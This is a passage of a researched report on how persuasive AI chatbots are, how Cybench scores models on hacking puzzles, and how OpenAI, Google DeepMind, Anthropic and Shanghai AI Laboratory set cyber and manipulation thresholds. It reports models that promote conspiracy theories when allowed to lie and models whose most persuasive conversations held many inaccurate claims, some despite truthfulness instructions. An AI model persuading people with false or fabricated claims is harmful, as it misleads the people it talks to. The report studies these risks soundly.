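In 2024, it was unclear whether this ability depended on arguing for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and allowed the models to lie. Models arguing either side changed participants' beliefs substantially. But promoting the theories worked far less well when the models were restricted to accurate information,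 and one recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

The role of evidence has also become less clear. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extended the debunking method to breaking news, such as the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Models still lowered belief in conspiracy theories, even though nobody had yet assembled a body of facts for them to use. When more was known, as after the killing of Charlie Kirk, they relied heavily on the available facts.

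*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of giving the model personal details about someone, rather than their beliefs as Costello and colleagues had done. The researchers recruited 820 Americans for short online debates and randomly assigned each a side. The 30 topics ranged from whether to keep the penny in circulation to whether colleges should consider race in admissions. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4, and in half of the conditions the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers counted movement towards the opponent's side as persuasion.

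People who debated GPT-4 with access to their details had 81.7% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated another person. Odds are easy to misread here. If two outcomes are equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1, and raising them by 81.7% gives 1.817 to 1. The probability then rises from 50% to

1.817 / (1 + 1.817) ≈ 64.5%

The 82% advantage is sizeable, but it is an increase in odds, not in the number of people persuaded. The 95% confidence interval was also wide, from 26% to 161%. Without the personal details, GPT-4's advantage in odds was 21%, which could easily have been chance. Human debaters gained no significant advantage from the same details.

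The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), updates these figures only slightly. With 900 participants, the increase in odds was 81.2%, and GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties.

A few facts that many websites already hold about their users therefore seemed enough to give a model an advantage. Earlier experiments give some reason for caution. Salvi and colleagues cited one in which demographic details made no significant difference to how persuasive GPT-4's political messages were, and another in which tailored messages from ChatGPT worked better than generic ones. In their own study, participants defended randomly assigned sides on topics chosen so that anyone could argue about them without preparation. The final survey came immediately after the debate, so the study did not show whether changes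 of opinion lasted. The design also could not distinguish a model that picks reasons relevant to a person's life from one that exploits the person's weaknesses.

### How a hacking puzzle is scored

Tests of hacking avoid most of these difficulties because a computer can mark them without human judgement. The organisers of a capture-the-flag exercise hide a piece of text, called a flag, where only someone who exploits a deliberately planted weakness can read it. A program then compares the player's answer with the flag and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

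*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 such exercises into a public benchmark. The exercises came from four professional competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and covered six areas, including cryptography and website security. Competition organisers usually award points according to their own guess at how hard an exercise is. Cybench used a firmer measure of difficulty, first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team in the competition took to solve the exercise. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

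In the test, a model writes a command, software runs it on a machine with standard security tools, and the model uses the output to decide on its next command. Each model had one attempt at each puzzle and at most 15 rounds. Since a score of 0 doesn't show how close a model came to solving a puzzle, the researchers also divided the puzzles into steps, each with its own question and answer, and ran the models again with these steps as a guide.

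| Model | Puzzles solved without guidance | Steps answered correctly in the guided version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 8.2% |

The best model solved seven of the 40 puzzles. Without guidance, none of the eight models solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Of the puzzles that had taken less time than that, 73% were solved by at least one model. The 11 minutes is the time of the fastest team in a contest full of specialists, and an ordinary IT worker might need much longer for the same puzzle, or never solve it.

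The second column helps show where the difficulty lay. o1-preview, an early version of o1, answered nearly half of the individual steps but solved only a tenth of whole puzzles. It often knew enough to answer a step once a question had pointed to it. Working out which step to take next was harder, and the most difficult puzzles needed insights that take experts hours to reach.

The software around the model also affected the results. In a further round with three attempts per puzzle, Zhang and colleagues replaced the basic command line with a more flexible one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had each solved 17.5% of the puzzles with the basic version. With the flexible one, Claude solved 20% and GPT-4o solved 10%.

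The number of attempts can change a score even more. For o1, OpenAI used over a hundred puzzles of its own choosing and allowed 12 attempts at each, with up to 60 rounds per attempt. The model solved 46% of the puzzles at high-school level, 13% at college level and 13% at professional level, and OpenAI rated it Low for cybersecurity. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on any one attempt, and its attempts are independent. In 12 attempts its chance of at least one success is

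1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

The 72% figure applies to an attacker who can retry all day without anyone noticing, and the 10% figure applies if the first failure sets off an alarm.

The same system card shows that first results can mislead. METR, an organisation that tests how well models work autonomously, initially found that o1 did worse than a public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a varied set of computer tasks. After METR adapted its software to o1, for instance by having the model choose among six options at each step, o1 outperformed Claude running on the basic software. METR still thought that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, such as failures to use the tools correctly. OpenAI therefore described its own results as a lower bound.

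A score can also be too high if the model saw the solutions during training. Zhang and colleagues mention a study of a student competition in which Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 finals but scored zero in the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 puzzles may have been harder, but memorization seems the more likely explanation. To reduce this risk, Cybench used recent puzzles, nearly half of which were newer than the training data of every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This protection is temporary, because the puzzles and their solutions are public and later models can train on them.

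### What the puzzles leave out

Players in a capture-the-flag exercise know that there is a way in. The Cybench team wrote a solution for each puzzle and checked that it worked. A real attacker may spend weeks on a system that has no usable weakness, and has to decide when to give up. Players also often receive the program's source code, which an outsider attacking a company would seldom have.

Most of a puzzle takes place at the fourth of the seven attack stages that Rodriguez and colleagues use, exploiting a weakness. The organisers have already picked the target and opened a path to it. The exercise ends once the player has the flag, so the player doesn't have to install a foothold, control a machine from outside or carry off data unnoticed. Because nobody is watching, the player can also make many noisy mistakes without consequence, whereas a few might alert the security team in a monitored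 network.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that each puzzle typically tests a single skill, whereas a real operation may chain several weaknesses together. They still defend well-chosen puzzles as reasonable proxies, and some of theirs use flaws that researchers had found in real software. A model that fails most professional-level puzzles could still be useful to a criminal, who doesn't have to attack a fixed target as in a puzzle. The criminal can try thousands of organisations and break into one that forgot to install an update, which may take less skill than a hard competition problem.

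OpenAI's staff noticed that o1 often began with a sensible plan and could correct errors in its own code, but sometimes did not switch to another plan when the first one failed. The ability to change plans is directly relevant to adaptive attacks, but a count of captured flags does not measure it separately from other skills.

Neither o1's Low rating nor the 11-minute ceiling helps in judging the multi-agent attack systems that Google's analysts described in November 2026. Testers have meanwhile turned to cyber ranges and to a measure called the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the time a human expert would need for the tasks it can complete.

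## Since 2025: developers agree on tracking cyberattacks and disagree on manipulation

In December 2024 OpenAI rated o1 Medium for persuasion, which had been one of its four categories in 2023. Four months later it dropped that category from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. The new version has three "tracked" categories: cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these before each release that the framework covers, and prepares safeguards in advance. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

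### What High and Critical now mean for cybersecurity

OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because they had not affected its work in practice. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one could open a route with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

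In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at a larger scale, for example by automating a whole operation against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It reaches Critical if, equipped with tools, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. This last criterion effectively describes an adaptive attack, because the model must choose its own steps.

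OpenAI's 2023 definition of Critical referred to exploits for all software, which nobody could test. The newer wording, "many" critical systems, is an improvement because a tester can try a sample of them. But OpenAI gives no number for "many" in the threshold and no standard for "reasonably hardened", so two testers could watch a model break into the same mid-sized company's network and disagree about whether it had reached High.

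If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI has to protect it against theft and put safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders can use it. Before large-scale use inside the company, OpenAI also has to have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

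Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or lower. The new rating describes ability alone, and OpenAI can release a High model once it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as a willingness to release high-risk models. The change is probably smaller than that sounds, since the old rule also took safeguards into account. But OpenAI no longer has to rate the model with safeguards, so more depends on judgement.

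To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version that almost never refuses requests. It decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and can order closer study by experts. The company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

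*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one but expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. It also argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly, and find that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause was an early sign of a race to the bottom. Requiring stronger safeguards than the rival's gives little protection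 by itself, because even weak safeguards are stronger than none. The protection therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own estimate of overall risk.

### The five criteria applied to persuasion

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these five criteria. It referred to its definition of severe harm but did not go through the criteria one by one. Checking persuasion against each criterion gives a more mixed result than OpenAI's conclusion suggests.

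A risk is **plausible** if someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. This criterion is the weakest ground for leaving persuasion out, because a campaign could talk large numbers of people out of a vaccine during an epidemic or incite violence against a minority. OpenAI's framework already considers persuasion when it helps a model complete a cyberattack. Its description of long-range autonomy, a capability OpenAI studies but does not track, includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. The path to harm through public opinion is longer, however, and other people have a chance to interrupt it at each step.

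OpenAI's strongest argument is that the risk is hard to measure. Its tests must closely track the potential for severe harm, and the persuasion tests of 2024 fell far short of that. Anthropic measured a change of about a point on a seven-point scale, and OpenAI's evaluators judged whether a Reddit reply looked convincing. Neither test helps much in estimating whether a model could change the course of an epidemic. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended OpenAI on these grounds, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a chemical or cyber attack.

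Whether persuasion could be **severe** depends heavily on the definition. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, so a campaign that swung a national election would not qualify unless the new government then caused harm on that scale. Shevlane and colleagues had also counted comparable social and political disruption, so the same campaign might qualify under their definition. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution and two other policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was ignoring context, because persuasion could be existentially dangerous to some individuals, such as children, and in authoritarian states. Harm to an individual child is serious but falls far below OpenAI's threshold, so that example is a better argument against the threshold than against the way OpenAI applied it.

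The definition is a much weaker reason to ignore the Critical level of 2023. A model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest could clearly cause severe harm, for example by talking a power station's staff into sabotage or a bank's staff into handing over its funds. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that threshold against OpenAI for this reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI can reasonably answer that no model was close to the threshold in 2025, but a framework for dangerous capabilities is supposed to cover them before models have them.

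A risk is **net new** if nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, at the same scale and cost and by the same kind of actor, without frontier AI. Propaganda is ancient, which seems to settle the matter, but the conditions about scale, cost and actor reopen it. Suppose someone wants a ten-minute conversation with each of 50 million voters:

50,000,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 8.3 million hours

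That is more than 4,000 people working full-time for a year, or about $167 million in wages at $20 an hour. A large state could already pay for this, but a small political group could not. A persuasive chatbot would be new for such a group, provided the group could also get the voters to talk to it. OpenAI reads the criterion this generously for cybersecurity. Criminals have broken into computers for decades, and the harm OpenAI describes at the High level is more automation and a larger volume of existing cyberattacks. If larger volume makes an old kind of attack net new, the same reasoning should apply to persuasion.

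The last criterion is that the harm must be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people feel it at once or that nobody can feasibly repair it. Persuasion usually doesn't meet this criterion, because opinions change slowly, opponents can respond, and platforms can remove accounts. Costello and colleagues found that debunking conversations partly reversed even firm beliefs. The exceptions involve deadlines. If a false story spreads the night before an election, voters may stop believing it within a week, but they will already have voted.

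Persuasion is hard to measure, its harms probably develop too slowly to meet OpenAI's criteria, and it has trouble meeting the severity criterion partly because of how OpenAI defines severe harm. A tracked risk has to meet all five criteria, so OpenAI could defend not tracking persuasion in 2025. Its decision to leave persuasion out of its "research categories" as well is harder to defend. These categories are for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, so the difficulty of measuring persuasion, which is the most convincing objection to tracking it, is also a good reason to make it a research category. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats there, even though it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

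Mowshowitz objected to this omission in particular. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI. He also put the company's argument to o3, one of OpenAI's models. Its response described the argument as logically coherent but strategically unconvincing, and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. A chatbot's opinion of its maker's policy is poor evidence, but OpenAI's own criteria support the recommendation.

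OpenAI wrote that it continued to research models' persuasive abilities and their effects on emotional well-being. But a set of promises attached to research categories disappeared: to develop threat models and better tests, to share summaries of findings where feasible, and to have the Safety Advisory Group review the results and consider changes to the framework.

### Rules of use instead of a threshold

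OpenAI handles persuasion through rules and detection instead of a threshold. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three measures: OpenAI forbids people to use its products to manipulate political views, restricts their use for campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse, including influence operations. The company also supports technical standards and state laws that would help people see where content came from.

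This fits influence operations better than manipulation in conversation. Investigators can look for suspicious accounts, repeated themes and links to known propagandists, none of which exist when a developer tests a model before release. But they can see only what passes through the company's own service, and only after the activity has begun. A person talked into a bad decision by a chatbot may leave no such pattern, and the company's records show what the person typed but not what they did later.

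Oren Etzioni, who had questioned the fuss over GPT-2 in 2019, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was now wrong to downgrade deception, given how persuasive language models had become. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was troubled that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who was more neutral, thought OpenAI might be reclassifying persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. He noted that how well AI persuades people in politics was still contested.

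Bogen's complaint would be much stronger if OpenAI's tests had shown persuasion nearing the High level, and its tests of o1 did not. But once a company stops assigning levels, outsiders have no rating to show them whether its models are nearing High.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

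The document describes three tiers, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other risks, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI therefore commits to treating manipulation as a possible source of severe harm, but doesn't commit to a point at which it would act. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

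The cyber tiers are more specific. The top two largely repeat High and Critical, with a few useful additions. Tier 2 covers substantial help to small organisations, so it specifies the relevant kind of attacker. It also mentions both long, stealthy campaigns and short, aggressive ones. One example of Tier 3 is the ability to adapt to hardened defences, the closest OpenAI comes to a threshold for adaptive attacks. OpenAI also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

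### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses capability thresholds that the company calls critical capability levels. Version 3, published in September 2025, added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if its manipulative abilities are enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, resulting in additional expected harm at a severe scale. Version 3.1, from April 2026, still includes a manipulation level.

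Most of the words in this definition narrow it. "Systematically" excludes a model that occasionally persuades someone by luck. "Substantially" excludes small movements, such as one point on Anthropic's scale. Because the definition covers behaviours as well as beliefs, a survey of opinions is not enough, and testers must also check whether people act differently. "Over the course of interactions" suggests conversations rather than single messages, so a model could be excellent at writing fake news and still fall below the level.

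The definition is still far from something a tester could apply. DeepMind gives no number for how often a model must succeed or how far people must move. The comparison is also open: an effect can be large next to no message at all and small next to a skilled human. "Substantially" can pull against "expected harm" too, as two imaginary models show:

| | People reached | Share who make a harmful choice because of the model | People harmed |
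|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Model B | 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 |

Model A changes behaviour far more in each conversation, but Model B harms 200 times as many people. A study with a few thousand participants would probably detect no effect from Model B. Only Model A qualifies if "substantially" refers to the effect on each person. If the word refers to the effect on a population, Model B fits it better, and a developer's estimate of how many people will use its model could matter more than any of its experimental results.

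DeepMind acknowledges much of this with the word "exploratory". DeepMind and OpenAI agree that nobody can yet measure manipulation well. OpenAI is waiting for better tests before it sets a threshold, while DeepMind has set a vague one and is trying to develop tests for it, so experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues have a place in its release decisions. DeepMind's choice seems better, mainly because a written threshold obliges the company to check whether its models reach it. But this threshold is so loosely defined that if a company declares a model has not reached it, outsiders will find it very hard to show otherwise.

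### Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Anthropic took a third position. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. Its examples included finding new exploit chains and running large, hard-to-detect intrusions. It also considered limiting the most capable models to certain users.

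Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that persuasion could pose a risk, but thought the capability was too poorly understood to include in its commitments. It therefore did not require any response to the results of its own persuasion tests. Its position is close to OpenAI's view of measurement, though Anthropic did not use a list of criteria to reach it.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tracks both cyberattacks and manipulation. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In the framework, a "yellow line" is an early warning and a "red line" marks a risk that the developer must not accept. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can go into routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone, between the two lines, needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the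 red zone, the developer has to suspend its development or release.

When the laboratory first applied this scheme, also in July 2025, it put most of the models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, while none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. Its technical report of February 2026 again treats the two as separate risks, alongside strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The July results run against OpenAI's view that, of the two, cybersecurity is the risk worth tracking. They do not show that persuasion was the more dangerous ability, because a yellow line is meaningful only if the test behind it is sound, and a line for persuasion can easily be set too low.

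### Where the thresholds agree

| Developer and document | Cyber threshold | Manipulation threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds exploits in many hardened systems, or runs new kinds of attack, unaided | None | High: safeguards before release and large-scale internal use. Critical: halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
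| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | Three tiers, the top two close to High and Critical | Listed as a risk, without tiers | No release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale | Exploratory: systematic and substantial change in high-stakes contexts | A reviewed safety argument before release |
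| Anthropic, policy of May 2025 | No formal threshold; under investigation | None | Further study, with limited access as an option for cyber |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) | Yellow and red lines | Yellow and red lines | Yellow: controlled release. Red: suspend development or release |

All four developers single out cyberattacks, and OpenAI's criteria help to explain why. Attacks on hospitals and fuel pipelines have already shown how the harm happens. Testers can measure whether an exploit works, and the damage is often immediate. Developers also have a common interest here, because an attacker can pick the least protected model. OpenAI expects that people could misuse any company's frontier model for cyberattacks. It works with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, to agree on how attackers might use the models and which steps AI would make easier.

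Developers agree more on tracking cyberattack capabilities than on where to set the threshold. DeepMind's level depends on how much a model adds to the harm attackers can do, so testers have to estimate uplift. Both examples in OpenAI's High level involve automation. A model that made skilled criminals five times faster but could do little alone might reach DeepMind's level, while OpenAI's testers might disagree about whether it had removed a bottleneck. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found more agreement on procedure. Developers plan to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities, set times for testing, and name conditions for halting development. METR still describes each policy as a distinct approach to managing risk.

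### The revision OpenAI promised in August 2026

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical, but in August 2026 it had to apply the existing text. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a forthcoming model, and repeated the 2025 wording of the threshold. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, whereas the framework prescribes halting all further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

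Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and release, and to better reflect what future models can do and where they run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite. OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face, Astra's hacking ability and fast progress in its own research as reasons for the change, but did not mention persuasion.

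In mid-November OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework. In its announcement of the GPT-6.2 models, quoted by ptd (2026) in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, OpenAI links to that framework and rates the models against its Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections for the same three tracked categories but none for persuasion.

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards during research, internal use and public release but does not replace the framework. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI described investigations after release into cyberattacks, biological weapons, the copying of its models, and misbehaviour by the models. The list does not include influence operations, although in 2025 OpenAI offered investigations of them as part of its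 substitute for a persuasion threshold.

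## 2025 and 2026: experiments on people's beliefs and choices

When OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025, the published experiments had tested a handful of models on a few thousand people each. Researchers have since run much larger experiments to find out what makes a model persuasive, compare models with expert human persuaders, and measure what people do with their money as well as what they say they believe.

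### Size, training and instructions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried to separate the possible causes of a chatbot's persuasiveness. They collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers compared final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of ten points means that people ended up, on average, ten points closer to the model's side than they otherwise would have.

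To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open-weight models of very different sizes the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.8 points. Among commercial models, which each developer trains in its own way, they found no reliable relationship. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

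They also tried two ways of training models to be more persuasive. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect. The other method used a second model to predict which of several possible replies would shift opinion most, and it increased the open-weight models' effect on opinion by 2.3 points. One of these models, small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. A developer's release rules do little to prevent this kind of training, because anyone with modest resources can download a small model and train it.

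The last factor was the model's instructions. Each conversation used one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. Models told to rely on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to persuade. Some techniques that psychologists and campaigners favor, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to persuade.

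None of these factors accounts for most of the effect. The conditions in the study moved people 9.4 points on average, and the researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9.

### More claims, less accuracy

Models that argued from facts seem to have done better because they made more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in the conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and fewer than ten under other instructions.

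Accuracy fell as the claims multiplied. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o the figure was 78% under other instructions and 62% when it was told to use facts. In the most persuasive conditions models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the averages for the whole study were 5.6 claims and 16%. The number of inaccurate claims in a conversation was therefore roughly

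22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6, compared with 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9

The false claims probably did not persuade better than true ones. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also found that, for a given total number of claims, having more false ones made no difference to persuasion. A likely explanation is that people cannot check claims during a nine-minute conversation, so a false claim works about as well as a true one.

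This makes the results hard to classify as rational persuasion or manipulation. Many of these conversations contained both sound evidence and false claims, and a change on a 100-point scale does not show which caused it.

### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could change people's views of candidates. More than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, then talked for about six minutes with a model that argued for one of them. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. A researcher quoted by Scientific American called the shift "not a huge effect".

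The effects were larger in Canada and Poland than in the American presidential race. Models moved Canadian and Polish voters' ratings by about ten points before the 2025 elections, according to an article republished by Brewminate. A smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics produced shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points. Six minutes with a model may have changed Americans' views of Harris and Trump so little because they had already heard a great deal about both candidates.

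Facts mattered here too, as the model's effect fell by more than half when the researchers prevented it from using them (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*). Models arguing for right-wing positions made more inaccurate claims, and Vargiu and Nai (2025) wrote in a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that this happened even when the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful. About a third of the effect remained after a month. If that proportion held for the likely Trump voters, their 3.9-point shift would have shrunk to about 1.3 points.

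Nature Asia pointed out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Experts consulted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that the participants had volunteered and that nobody measured how they voted. A candidate's rating can also change without changing a person's vote, since someone who moves from 10 to 20 on the scale still prefers the other candidate.

### Compared with adverts and expert persuaders

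*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a 30-to-60-second campaign advert on three policy issues and found no consistent evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. The psychologist Sacha Altay, by contrast, said the effects in the studies by Lin and Hackenburg were much bigger than those of ordinary campaigns. Both can be true if adverts work better in experiments than in real life, where many people ignore them. The same could be true of chatbots.

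The most demanding comparison with people came in June 2026. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models and human persuaders discuss British policies by text with members of the public. The skilled persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and researched them in advance.

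| Human persuaders | Condition of the AI | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | Unrestricted | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Unrestricted | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Unrestricted | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | Unrestricted | 4.1 |
| The same 43 coached debaters | Limited to human message length and writing speed | 0.0 |

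The last row is the most informative. The unrestricted AI wrote about 294 words per reply and began almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. This is better evidence that volume matters than the earlier correlation between claims and persuasion, because the researchers changed the volume themselves. But they changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show that the number of claims alone was responsible.

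The coaching results fit the same explanation. After practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would add only about half a point. Their measured gain was one point, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. However, the canvassers were communicating by text, so they lost any advantage they get from working face to face, as they usually do.

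OpenAI judged in 2024 that o1 did not outperform the best human writers, but the best models of 2026 outperform skilled people in text conversation.

### Why personal details add so little

In 2024 Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 did best in debates when it had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation. Most of the evidence since then suggests that such details matter much less. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's tailored political messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than its untailored ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for tailored messages either.

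The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues gave the most precise estimate of the effect of personalisation. They tested three methods, ranging from giving the model a person's opinion and reasons to training it on nine further details such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

One reason may be that a model learns what it needs from the other person's replies. A person's explanation of why they oppose a policy is more useful to the model than their age or job. Costello and colleagues' debunking conversations relied on this kind of information. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the idea that data profiles make AI especially persuasive, but they do not show that adjusting to a person during a conversation is useless. They also did not test a model with access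 to months of someone's private conversations.

Studies also disagreed about whether conversation is more persuasive than a single message. Argyle and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger British experiments, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The British experiments are more convincing because small experiments can easily miss a difference of three points.

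### Manipulation in politics, money and health

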